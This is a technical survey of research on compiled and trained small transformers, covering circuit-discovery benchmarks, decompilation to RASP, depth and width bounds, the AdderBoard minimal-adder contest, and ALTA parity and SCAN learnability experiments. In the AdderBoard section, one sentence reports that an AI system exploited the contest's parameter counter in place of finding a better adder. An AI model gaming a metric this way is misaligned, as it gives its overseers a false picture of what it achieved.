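When researchers already know a model's circuit, they can count the errors made by methods that search for circuits automatically. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three such methods on 16 InterpBench models. Between 72% and 81% of their errors were missed connections, and the rest were connections that did not belong to the circuit.

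Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave language models the correct circuit and asked them what its parts do. The study used 84 InterpBench models with 163 labelled components. For example, the right answer for `frac_prevs` is that an MLP marks the "x" tokens and an attention head averages the marks. The language models could inspect activations, form a hypothesis and test it with interventions.

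The best one put 79% of the components in the correct category out of five, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. The best result for describing a model's whole task was 83%. Detailed descriptions of single components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger language models' first hypothesis usually fitted the observations, and that most of their failures came later, from incomplete tests or code that did not run.

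Even the usual score for a circuit can mislead. Researchers normally score a circuit by replacing all signals from outside it and checking whether the output stays close to the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, made by swapping components in and out of known circuits. It examined how often the circuit with the better score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new inputs.

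When the replacement signals came from other inputs, the score chose the worse circuit in 0.7% to 16.3% of the pairs on ten InterpBench tasks. On nine of the tasks, the chosen circuit was worse by about five percentage points or less on average. When the replacements were zeros, the score chose the worse circuit in up to 70% of pairs, and the difference could exceed 50 points. Zeros give the components inside the circuit inputs that never occur in normal use, so the score partly measures how well the circuit works on unusual inputs. In 96 of 100 selected cases, Geng and colleagues reversed the wrong preference by restoring some of the original signals.

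In this comparison, the circuits that came with the InterpBench models reproduced between 97.33% and 100% of the full models' answers on new inputs. This supports the claim that training had kept the circuits intact.

### From weights back to programs

If compression preserves a program, it should be possible to recover the program from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen tried to recover programs from the weights of uncompressed Tracr models. They compiled about 533,000 random programs and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into RASP. It reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and 73% of its answers computed the right function.

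Some of the inexact answers are written differently from the original program but always produce the same results. In one case the decompiler wrote "the absolute value of $x$" where the original had "$x$ if positive, otherwise 0". Because $x$ was a count, it was never negative, so the two expressions were always equal and the model's behaviour could not show which one the original program contained.

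The decompiler depends on the tidy form of Tracr's weights and is about a thousand times larger than the models it decompiles. Thurnherr and Riesen suggested compressed Tracr models as a next step towards trained networks, because training has already mixed the compressed models' dimensions.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, skipped that step and decompiled small transformers that they had trained normally. They trace every path by which information about tokens and positions can reach a layer, and write each path as a separate variable. This undoes the packing, because the variables have named dimensions again, such as one for each token, however narrow the residual stream is. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalisation, which was nearly true for most of the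 models on which the method worked.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the first translation had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then cut every part whose removal made little difference to the output, leaving three lines that count the tokens, use the counts as scores and pick the highest.

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the short program agreed with the model on at least 90% of inputs. Decompilation succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which the transformers handled inputs longer than those in training, and for none of the three on which they did not. For formal languages, it succeeded for nine of the 14 on which the models handled longer inputs and for none of the other three. A program that meets the 90% threshold can still miss some of the model's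 behaviour. But the pruning intervenes on the model's own connections, so a program that survives it has stronger support than one that merely gives the same answers.

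## How many layers and how much width a program needs

Every compiled transformer gives an upper bound on size, because it shows that the program can run with that many layers and dimensions. A lower bound requires a proof that no smaller transformer can run the program, whatever its weights. A compiled model can be much larger than the program needs. For example, `frac_prevs` compiles to 14 dimensions but still works in about six after compression.

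### Where compilers waste size

Tracr assigns operations to layers with a simple heuristic and does not search for the shortest arrangement. A better scheduler could save some layers, but even a perfect one would leave parts of some layers unused, because every standard layer has an attention part followed by an MLP. If ten attention heads each need the previous head's result, they take ten layers, and all ten MLPs are idle if there is no other work for them. In Loom, four of the eight layers use only their MLPs, so the attention parts of those layers are idle.

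Most of the wasted width comes from giving every variable its own dimensions for the whole computation. Suppose a program computes ten one-hot variables in a row, each with 20 values and each needed only to compute the next. Tracr would reserve 200 dimensions. At most two of the variables are in use at once, so a compiler could manage with 40 dimensions by reusing them, much as ordinary compilers reuse a processor's registers. The compiler would have to erase old values first, as ALTA does with the outputs of its heads, and that takes extra hidden units.

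Dimensions can't always be reused. Loom's instructions LOAD and FIND each have their own temporary storage, 18 dimensions in total, although no instruction needs both. Turkcan keeps them separate because the attention heads for LOAD and FIND both run in every pass, whatever the instruction, and would interfere with each other if they shared the space. Separate dimensions are also useful in a model built for interpretability research, because they let anyone read any variable at any layer.

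### Parity with many layers or many rules

Shaw and colleagues wrote sequential and counting programs for parity in ALTA, and these programs show how much a model's size can depend on the algorithm.

| | Sequential, relative positions | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| Applied layers for $N$ bits | $N - 1$, or $N$ with a start token | 1 |
| Rules for inputs of up to 20 bits | 7 | 31 |
| Rules for inputs of up to 1,000 bits | 7 | 1,501 |
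| Inputs on which it works | any length | any length, up to a fixed number of ones |
| Precision | the same for every length | grows with the number of ones |

The rule counts for 20 bits come from Shaw and colleagues and are for versions of the programs that keep only the rules and conditions needed for inputs of that length. The count of 1,501 follows from the same pattern, with 500 rules for the odd numbers up to 1,000 and 1,001 rules to erase the head's possible outputs.

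The counting program is limited by the number of ones, so the version with 31 rules works on a sequence of 40 bits if at most 20 of them are ones. A sequential program that uses absolute positions and was built for 20 bits can't handle a 21st.

Counting also needs more precision as the number of ones grows, because the head's outputs for $w$ and $w+1$ ones differ by only about one part in $w$. Half-precision numbers have 11 significant bits, so they stop distinguishing neighbouring counts somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000. The sequential program doesn't need this extra precision because it stores only exact bits.

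One might expect the seven-rule program to need less arithmetic, but it applies its rules at every position in every pass. For 1,000 bits that comes to about seven million rule evaluations, compared with 1.5 million for the counting program. (Skipping positions that have halted would roughly halve the larger figure.)

The tree arrangement takes ten passes for 1,024 bits, which puts it between the other two. However, each pass has to read from twice as far away as the last, so a version with relative positions would need ten heads and a counter that selects among them. None of the three programs is smallest in every respect, so which one counts as the smallest for parity depends on whether layers, rules, heads or bits of precision are scarce.

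### Why an address takes log n dimensions

Loom's width follows a formula. With $n$ positions and integers of $N$ bits, it is

$$d = 9\log_2 n + 8N + 1.$$

An address takes $\log_2 n$ dimensions because Loom stores it in binary, with one bit per dimension. There is space for nine addresses:

- the three addresses in an instruction, and the scratchpad's copy of them
- the program counter
- the position's own address
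- a temporary pointer for LOAD

The eight groups of $N$ dimensions hold the stored integer, the two numbers to subtract, three values fetched from memory, the value FIND searches for, and the memory cell's index. The last dimension marks the scratchpad.

This is the layout of the SUBLEQ machine by Giannou and colleagues, with its $8\log_2 n + 3N + 1$ dimensions, plus temporary storage and the cell indices. Turkcan describes three configurations, all with 8-bit integers:

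| Positions | Width | Memory cells | Instructions | Numbers in the whole state | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 9 × 9 + 65 = 146 | 160 | 320 | 74,752 | 7.4 MB |
| 1,024 | 9 × 10 + 65 = 155 | 64 | 928 | 158,720 | 16 MB |
| 2,048 | 9 × 11 + 65 = 164 | 224 | 1,792 | 335,872 | 29 MB |

Doubling the number of positions adds only nine dimensions, but the state and the file still roughly double in size. With one-hot addresses, the width for 1,024 positions would be 9 × 1,024 + 65 = 9,281.

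If each dimension reliably holds $b$ bits, $k$ dimensions can distinguish at most $2^{bk}$ addresses, so $bk$ must be at least $\log_2 n$ to distinguish $n$ addresses. The binary code, with one bit per dimension, therefore uses the fewest dimensions possible unless each dimension holds more bits. Percepta's machine fits an address into two dimensions, but one of them holds the square of the address and needs about $2\log_2 n$ bits.

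### How Loom got from ten layers to eight

Turkcan compares Loom with a ten-layer SUBLEQ machine and lists three changes. Direct subtraction saves two layers, computing the jump condition and the next address together saves one, and moving a rounding step into an existing layer saves another. That makes four, which would leave six layers, not eight. Comparing the machines stage by stage accounts for the difference:

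| Stage | SUBLEQ machine, by Turkcan's count | Loom |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Read the operands | 2 | 1 |
| Follow a pointer or search the memory | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract | 3 | 1 |
| Write the result | 1 | 1 |
| Decide on the jump and set the next address | 3 | 2 |
| Correct errors | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

Loom saves four of the baseline's layers but adds two new ones, one for pointers and searches and one for error correction. The list of changes doesn't quite match the stages. The fourth saving comes from reading the operands, not from the rounding step that Turkcan counts, which has no layer of its own in the baseline.

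Giannou and colleagues give nine layers for their SUBLEQ machine. By that figure, Loom has only one fewer layer, though it supports 21 more instructions.

A machine of this kind needs at least three layers with attention if it works in the usual order, fetching an instruction, then reading the operands, then writing the result. A different design could remove one of these steps by having every instruction position look up its own operands in parallel before the program counter selects one of them. A general lower bound would also have to cover designs nobody has thought of. The shortest SUBLEQ transformer mentioned so far is the four-layer model that Claude Code wrote for Papailiopoulos.

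### Lower bounds on depth

One or two layers are enough to compute parity if precision can grow with input length, so parity can't show that longer inputs need more layers. Researchers looking for such a proof usually study function composition. Suppose a text describes several relations among five people, such as "teacher of" and "neighbour of", and each relation matches every person with one of the five, never matching two people with the same one. A question then chains $k$ relations together, such as "Who is the teacher of the neighbour of the teacher of Anna?" Following the chain one step at a time takes about $k$ layers. A transformer could also combine adjacent relations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about $\log_2 k$ layers.

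It probably can't do this in a fixed number of layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) sets out the argument, which uses two classes of problems:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a reasonable number of threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of ordinary two-input gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

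TC⁰ circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision, such as a number of bits that grows logarithmically with input length. Composing relations among five people is as hard as any problem in NC¹ if the relations generate the alternating group $A_5$, the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. A fixed-depth transformer that solved it for every $k$ would put all of NC¹ inside TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody seems to have proved it.

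The argument allows many shortcuts for easier problems. Giannou and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues, who found that shallow transformers can reproduce some finite automata exactly, using fewer layers than the automaton takes steps. The automaton that computes parity is one example. Liu and colleagues also found that ordinary training can find these solutions. If every automaton had such a shortcut, complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different would be the same.

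Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that depth must grow with $k$, not how fast, so it can't exclude a five-layer transformer for chains of 1,000 relations. Depth here means the number of layers applied, so a looped model can meet the requirement by repeating a single layer.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* avoids the conjecture. The 2024 paper of that title proves that a decoder-only transformer with $L$ layers cannot solve a task called $L$-sequential function composition if

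$$H\,d\,p \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the input, $H$ the number of heads, $d$ the width and $p$ the number of bits of precision. The result holds for $L$ up to roughly $\log\log n$. It was the first lower bound for transformers with several layers that needs no unproved assumption.

The exponent makes the bound very weak at realistic sizes. A small transformer with one head, 64 dimensions and 16 bits has $Hdp = 1{,}024$. For one layer the exponent is 1/16, so the theorem applies only to inputs of at least $2^{160}$ tokens, or about $10^{48}$. For two layers, the minimum is $2^{2560}$ tokens. The theorem shows that depth matters for long enough inputs, but a compiler's author can't use it to work out how many layers a particular program needs.

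The proof also relies on positions in a decoder-only transformer being unable to attend to later ones, but positions in Loom and in ALTA's standard models can attend in both directions. According to *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, an unconditional lower bound for such encoder-only models would probably bring a breakthrough in circuit complexity, where theorists have been stuck for decades.

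The composition task in the theorem is also harder than following a chain of relations, because its functions take two arguments. For plain chains, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* proves a bound only for transformers with restricted attention patterns, and says the general case appears to be open. Earlier proofs show that one layer is too few for some compositions, but not how many layers are enough.

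Results that depend on conjectures need checking again after the autumn of 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about the field, reports an OpenAI proof that the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) is false. The hypothesis dates from 1999 and concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. It holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. The new algorithm needs only about

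$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

which grows more slowly. The stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, fails as well. Any limit on transformers that assumes either one has therefore lost its support.

The argument about $A_5$ uses neither. TC⁰ and NC¹ contain much easier problems than 3-SAT, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't help show that the two classes are equal. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof that random choices add no power to algorithms with logarithmic memory. The problems those algorithms can solve form a class just above NC¹. But as of 7 October 2026, none of the catalogue's titles in theoretical computer science announced a proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different or that they are equal.

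### How much fits into a given width

Superposition changes the question of width, because a feature no longer needs a dimension of its own. Suppose $m$ features have random directions in $d$ dimensions, with every entry equal to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, and $s$ of them are active at once. A feature counts as active if the dot product with its direction is above 1/2. A standard bound on sums of random signs limits the chance that interference corrupts a particular reading to $e^{-d/(8s)}$. All $m$ readings are then correct with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

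$$d \ge 8s\,\ln\frac{m}{\delta}.$$

Representing a million features, with ten active at once and a 1% chance of any error, requires about 1,500 dimensions, whereas Tracr would use a million. With 100 active features, the requirement rises to about 15,000, so the saving depends heavily on how few features are active.

These figures are upper bounds on the width needed. Counting the states the vector must distinguish gives a lower bound. There are about $2^{178}$ ways to choose ten active features out of a million, so at 16 bits per dimension any code needs at least 12 dimensions. A vector that narrow would probably need an elaborate decoder, whereas the 1,500 dimensions allow each feature to be read with one dot product.

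Computing with features takes more room than storing them. Suppose an MLP has 10,000 possible input features and a million outputs, each the AND of some pair of features. There are about 50 million pairs, so specifying one output takes about 25.6 bits, and specifying all million outputs takes about 25.6 million bits. If the input and output directions are fixed in advance, the weights have to contain this information, which requires at least 1.6 million weights at 16 bits each. An MLP with $4d$ hidden units has $8d^2$ weights, so its width $d$ must be at least 447.

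In general, ten times the width allows at most about 100 times as many operations, while the number of features that can be stored can grow exponentially with the width. This limit on operations applies to arbitrary lists of pairs. The argument gives no comparable limit for a regular pattern, such as the AND of every feature with its neighbour, because such a pattern has a much shorter description. Most programs people write are regular in this sense.

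A network can compute many more operations than it has hidden units. One known kind of construction uses 10,000 hidden units to approximate the AND of every pair of 10,000 inputs. Each unit adds up a random tenth of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. About 100 units are connected to both inputs of any given pair, and the average of their outputs approximates the AND. If only those two inputs are active, all of these units output 1, so the average is 1. If only one of them is active together with some third input, the AND is false, and only the units also connected to the third input output 1. These are about a tenth of the units, so the average is about 0.1.

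If at most two inputs are active, the next layer can read any of the 50 million ANDs from the same 10,000 hidden units. This is consistent with the count of weights, because the next layer's weights now select the pairs. The false readings grow as more inputs become active.

Such savings need sparse inputs. The 2026 experiments with a fourth-power loss used sparse inputs, but the sorting and reversal programs that Bereska and colleagues compressed in 2025 probably have too few sparse features to benefit.

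### The smallest transformer that adds

Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. He then opened the problem to everyone as AdderBoard, a contest with separate rankings for trained weights and for weights that someone set by calculation.

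| Date | Weights set by calculation | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 36, cited by Zarechnev | 57, by Zarechnev |
| April 2026 | 10, on AdderBoard | 62, on AdderBoard |
| October 2026 | 5, by Ganesan's system | no newer figure |

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes the five-parameter model, which an AI agent designed in eight minutes from the contest rules. The model has one layer with two attention heads and represents each digit by a single number. It solved all 10,010 test problems, with three different sets of random numbers.

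The contest rules require a transformer that writes its answer one digit at a time, which makes the carry easy to compute. If the model writes the units first, it can work out each carry from digits that are already there. For 47 + 38, the units are 7 and 8, and the model writes 5. Since 7 + 8 − 5 = 10, there was a carry. In the tens column it writes 8, and 4 + 3 − 8 = −1, so that column produced no carry. The difference is always 9 or 10 with a carry and −1 or 0 without one, so a single threshold can separate the two cases. Ganesan confirms that the carry in the five-parameter model arises only from feeding written digits back in, and that the model uses a sigmoid as the gate.

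Matching up the digits takes no parameters. With ten-digit numbers separated by a plus sign, digits of equal place value are 11 tokens apart, which would explain why the position encoding repeats every 11 tokens. AdderBoard does not count a fixed encoding made of sines and cosines, and it counts a number only once if the model uses it in several places.

A model's parameter count can therefore fall without any change in its depth or width. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a model with one layer, a width of five and two hidden units. Its ten digit vectors lie on an arc of a circle, so three numbers (the radius, the starting angle and the spacing) replace a table of 20. One matrix with ten entries prepares the values for attention, forms the second half of the MLP and helps turn the result into a digit. Reusing it in the MLP reduced the parameter count from 67 to 57 without making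 the network narrower.

Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, a rival contest, sets nearly the same task but also counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers. Zarechnev's model has ten frozen values besides its 57 trained ones, and would score at least 67 there if it stored them as tensors. Parameter counts also don't reflect precision. Some AdderBoard entries use 64-bit numbers, and five of those hold 320 bits. Such rules encourage gaming. Ganesan gives the previous record as six, "disputed", or ten by strict rules. Ganesan also reports that in the session after the five-parameter result, the system exploited the parameter counter instead of finding a better adder.

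None of these records is a lower bound. Zarechnev called 36 to 40 parameters the "representational floor" because the smallest calculated models then known had that many, but the next month's table listed one with ten. He also concluded that detecting carries requires two hidden units because training failed with one. That failure is weak evidence about what other weights could do, since it involved one training method on one architecture, and a sigmoid can form a threshold by itself. The smallest calculated model has five parameters and the smallest trained one has 57. Some of that gap may reflect what training cannot find, and some only that fewer people have looked for small trained models.

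## Programs that can be compiled but are not learned

Compiled weights prove that a transformer can run a program. It is tempting to conclude that training would find such weights too, given enough examples, but that conclusion needs four more premises:

- The trained model has what the compiled one has, such as enough layers.
- The training examples rule out other programs. Any function that agrees with parity on all inputs of up to 20 bits fits a training set of such inputs equally well.
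- Among the weights that fit the examples, training favours those that carry out the intended program.
- The optimiser can get there from random weights, in small steps guided by the error.

The last premise can fail even for trivial tasks. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes an artificial language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. One can choose suitable weights by hand for a vocabulary of any size, even at a width of two. But when the researchers trained a model of width 576 on 41 million tokens, learning became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. They blame the output layer, although the larger vocabulary also reduced the occurrences of each symbol from about 40,000 to about 300.

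There is little theory on which compilable programs a transformer can learn. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) note in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* that few studies of handcrafted weights examine whether training can find those weights. They give preliminary bounds on how many examples a transformer needs to learn a C-RASP program. According to *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026), the question of which formal languages gradient descent can learn "remains wide open".

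### Training on a program's intermediate states

Ordinary training uses only inputs and final answers. To find out which premise fails, Shaw and colleagues also used trace supervision. They ran an ALTA program on every training input and recorded the variables before and after the MLP, at every position and in every layer. Each record became a pair of vectors, and they trained an MLP to produce the second from the first. The compiler supplied all the other weights, including those in the attention heads.

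The parity step worked out by hand earlier is one such pair. The MLP receives the values before the step and learns to produce the values after it.

This removes most of what makes ordinary training hard. The intermediate steps are supplied to the MLP, and no gradient has to pass through 20 layers. If the model still fails on new inputs, the likely cause is that the examples don't fully determine the program. Trace supervision requires the finished program, so it is more useful for diagnosis than for learning unknown algorithms. Shaw and colleagues suggest a looser version, which they left to future work. It would only require that a linear classifier can read the variables from the residual stream, and it would need no compiled weights.

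### Minimal programs

Whether the examples leave part of a program open can be checked without training anything. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the list of all variable assignments that reach the MLP when the program runs on the training inputs. A set of rules is minimal with respect to $\mathcal{D}$ if it meets two requirements:

1. Removing any rule changes the MLP's output for at least one assignment in $\mathcal{D}$.
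2. Removing any condition from any rule changes the MLP's output for at least one assignment in $\mathcal{D}$.

(The second requirement has to exempt the condition on the old value of the variable that the rule changes. Removing `done` = 0 from the rule that sets `done` to 1 would never change a result, but the compiler needs that condition.)

The same program can be minimal for one training set and not for another. If all training inputs have one or two bits, `done_left` is always 1 in the seven-rule parity program, because position 0 is done from the start. The three rules that test `done_left` would then work just as well without the test. But the shortened rules fail on the input 1, 0, 1. Position 2 no longer waits for position 1, so it marks itself as done in the first layer, with a parity of 1 instead of 0. Training inputs of three bits would make the test necessary.

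### Two theorems about the compiled weights

Shaw and colleagues connect minimality to training through a loss function for the MLP. Let $\hat\theta$ be the compiled weights, $z^n$ the vector for the $n$-th assignment in $\mathcal{D}$, and $f(\theta, z^n)$ the MLP's output, including the residual connection. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \big\lVert f(\theta, z^n) - f(\hat\theta, z^n)\big\rVert_1 + \alpha\big(\lVert W_1\rVert_1 + \lVert b\rVert_1 + \lVert W_2\rVert_1\big),$$

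where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. The first term measures the error, and the second penalises large weights. A strict coordinate-wise local optimum is a point at which a small change to any single weight, up or down, increases the loss. The theorems are:

- **Theorem 1.** If the rule set is not minimal with respect to $\mathcal{D}$, the compiled weights are not a strict coordinate-wise local optimum.
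- **Theorem 2.** If the rule set is minimal and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, they are.

Both cover programs with categorical variables only, and leave out the rules that erase the outputs of attention heads.

The proof of Theorem 2 goes through the weights one kind at a time. The compiled weights make no errors, so a change can't reduce the first term. If a weight is zero, any change increases the penalty. For a non-zero entry in $W_2$, minimality guarantees that its rule applies somewhere in $\mathcal{D}$, so changing the entry by $\epsilon$ causes an error of at least $\epsilon$ and reduces the penalty by at most $\alpha\epsilon$. For a rule's bias, minimality guarantees one case in which the rule applies and another in which exactly one of its conditions fails. Lowering the bias weakens the rule in the first case, and raising it partly activates the rule in the second. Lowering a 1 in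 $W_1$ also weakens the rule where it should apply, and raising it increases the penalty.

Theorem 1 is easy to prove for a rule that never applies. Shrinking the rule's entries in $W_2$ reduces the penalty without changing the outputs in $\mathcal{D}$.

The printed proof appears to be wrong about unnecessary conditions, because it assumes that their weights don't affect the error. A counterexample is the rule that sets `done` to 1 if `done` is 0 and `done_left` is 1, with training inputs of two bits. Lowering the weight for `done_left` from 1 to 0.9 reduces the hidden unit at position 1 from 1 to 0.9, so the new value of `done` is wrong. Raising the weight to 1.1 partly activates the rule at position 0, where it shouldn't apply. Changing only the bias causes similar errors. The compiled weights therefore pass the coordinate-wise test for this rule, even though one of its conditions is unnecessary.

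The loss does fall if the weight and bias change together. Changing the weight from 1 to 0.9 and the bias from −1 to −0.9 leaves every output in $\mathcal{D}$ the same and reduces the penalty. The compiled weights are therefore not a true local optimum, which is roughly what the theorem was meant to establish, but a test that moves one weight at a time can't detect this. For the same reason, compiled weights that satisfy Theorem 2 could still allow a lower loss if several weights changed at once.

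Even a true local optimum would only be a place where training could stop. Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee that training reaches it from random weights, that no other optimum fits the data as well, or that the program works on new inputs. It also doesn't directly cover the trace-supervised networks in the experiments, which used a squared-error loss and had many more hidden units than the program has rules.

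### Three programs for parity

The theorems suggest a testable prediction. If a program still works on new inputs after everything the training set doesn't need is removed, a model trained on the program's traces should work on those inputs too. In practice, Shaw and colleagues delete the rules that never apply and give default values to tokens and positions that never occur. They assume that every condition is necessary, so the gap in Theorem 1 doesn't affect these predictions.

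The models were trained on inputs of up to 20 bits and tested on inputs of 21 to 40 bits. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained on traces; guessing would score 50%.

| Program | Missing from its minimal version | Up to 20 bits | Longer inputs | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, relative positions | nothing that longer inputs need | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sequential, absolute positions | the later positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
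| Counting | rules for more than 20 ones | 100% | 78% | 50% |

The prediction was right for all three programs. The counting model scored 78% on longer inputs because many of them contain at most 20 ones. It was also the hardest to train. It needed 400,000 steps instead of 50,000, and Shaw and colleagues had to store the count as a categorical variable because the MLP learned parity more easily from that than from a fraction.

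They also trained eight kinds of transformer in the ordinary way, on final answers, with 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and relative or absolute positions. All eight reached 100% accuracy on inputs of up to 20 bits. On longer inputs they scored between 49% and 65%, and on inputs with more than 20 ones between 48% and 52%. The models with relative positions generalised somewhat to longer inputs, but only when the number of ones had appeared in training. When there were more ones than that, they gave the same answer to every input. The minimal counting program also fails at this point.

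Some researchers have suggested that transformers tend to learn the simplest program that fits the data. This result counts against that idea if simplicity is measured by the number of rules, because the sequential program has seven rules and the counting program has 31. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training may instead favour the program with the fewest layers.

The evidence for this preference is weaker than it would seem from the eight configurations. A model with eight layers can't run the sequential program on 20 bits, so only the 40-layer models could have used it. With relative positions, those models scored 54% and 55% on longer inputs, not much better than guessing. Shaw and colleagues compared the models' answers, not their internal variables, so the models may fail the way the counting program does without counting.

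### Parity among random weights

Fixed-depth transformers may also have trouble with parity for a more general reason, its high sensitivity. The sensitivity of an input is the number of its bits that would change the answer if flipped alone. Every input of $N$ bits has sensitivity $N$ for parity, while most have sensitivity 0 for the majority function, which returns the more common bit, because one flip rarely changes which bit is more common.

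Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, studied transformers with $L$ layers, width $D$ and layer normalisation. They prove that if the weights are random, the model almost surely has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

inputs with sensitivity 0, once $N$ is large enough. Parity has none. The weights that compute parity on arbitrarily long inputs, with a fixed minimum confidence, therefore take up no volume in the space of all weights, and a random start will miss them.

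Kövér and colleagues call such functions unlearnable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. Training often ends at parameter settings that occupy no volume. For example, only one slope fits the line $y = 2x$, and gradient descent finds it. The theorem also applies to the function that returns the first bit of its input, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. For eight layers and a width of 512, the size of the smaller models that Shaw and colleagues trained, the bound exceeds the total number of inputs until $N$ passes 200. It therefore can't explain failures at 21 to 40 bits, and it doesn't cover looped models whose depth grows with the input.

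The experiments by Kövér and colleagues are more relevant at these lengths. Random transformers had sensitivities concentrated near zero under all four initialisation methods tested. This bias remained after training, and models trained on parity never reached the right sensitivities.

### SCAN with up to 512 layers

The SCAN program, which parses commands and then writes out the actions, passes the minimality test. Shaw and colleagues reduced it to what the training set requires, and it still got every test example right on the four hardest splits of the data. One split tests on longer examples than those in training. The other three, known as MCD splits, combine familiar words in ways as different as possible from the training examples. The addition program does even better on the minimality test, since training sums of at most three digits are enough to determine a version that works for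 any length.

Ordinary training on SCAN failed almost completely. The table shows test accuracy for models with shared weights and relative positions. The layer counts are for the encoder, and the encoder and decoder each had 256 layers in the largest models.

| Test split | 2 layers | 16 layers | 64 layers | 256 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer examples | 11% | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| MCD 1 | 5% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
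| MCD 2 | 9% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| MCD 3 | 12% | 6% | 7% | 3% |

No other configuration scored above 13%. Yet every model fitted the training set, even those with two layers, so training must have found a shallow solution that doesn't generalize to the test set. The extra layers gave the models enough depth for the sequential algorithm, but nothing in the training data required them to use it.

The comparison is inexact because the compiled program uses only an encoder, while the trained models had an encoder and a decoder. Shaw and colleagues report no experiments with trace supervision on SCAN, so it remains open whether an MLP could learn the rules from the program's intermediate states.

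### Rewarding short descriptions

If training tends to settle on the wrong program, one remedy is to change what it rewards. In their 2025 paper, Shaw and colleagues tried to favour models with short descriptions. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a list of inputs $X$, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels $Y$. She can send a model $h$ first, and then whatever he needs to recover the labels from its predictions. In bits, the total is

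$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h).$$

They agreed beforehand on the prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over models. The first term is large for a model that memorises every answer, and the second is large for one that predicts badly.

The result depends on the prior, and the choice of prior seems arbitrary. The theory of Kolmogorov complexity limits this arbitrariness. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it, and switching to another programming language changes it by at most a constant. Shaw and colleagues prove that there are universal codes, whose shortest total is at most a constant longer than that of any other code of this two-part kind, whatever the data. Up to a constant, that shortest total is

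$$\min_f \big[K(f) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; f)\big].$$

No single transformer can have a universal code, because it has a limited number of layers and a limited context. Shaw and colleagues construct a series of codes for larger and larger transformers. For each size, the shortest total code length is at most a constant longer than the shortest that programs can achieve within certain limits on time and memory. As the limits rise, the bound approaches the universal one. The proof uses their compiled interpreter for Turing machines, which takes a fixed number of bits to describe. A program of $|z|$ bits adds only $|z|$ more.

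This guarantee applies to the shortest description that exists, which an optimiser may not find. The constant could also outweigh everything else on a small dataset.

The practical version replaces each weight with a probability distribution, so that gradients can adjust it. If $\beta$ is the distribution over all the weights, the objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\beta}\big[-\log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)\big],$$

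plus the cost of describing the prior. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits Alice needs to describe $\beta$ to someone who expects $\alpha$. A weight that can vary without harm is cheap, and a weight whose distribution equals the prior costs nothing. That is why unused space for a longer program doesn't count.

The prior is a mixture of several Gaussians, shared within groups of weights and adjusted during training along with the weights. Under this prior, weights that cluster around a few values, as compiled weights do, take few bits to encode. Suppose a weight has to convey one bit by its sign. With narrow peaks at −1 and 1, this takes one bit. With a single Gaussian centred on 0, it takes about 1.7 bits if the receiver is to read the sign correctly 99.9% of the time, and more for higher reliability. Shaw and colleagues prove that the objective keeps its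 theoretical guarantee with mixture priors.

They tested it on parity, with 100,000 training examples of up to 20 bits and a transformer of 42 applied layers:

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the model | Bits for the labels | Accuracy on 21 to 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | short description | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | short description | 870 | 0 | 100% |

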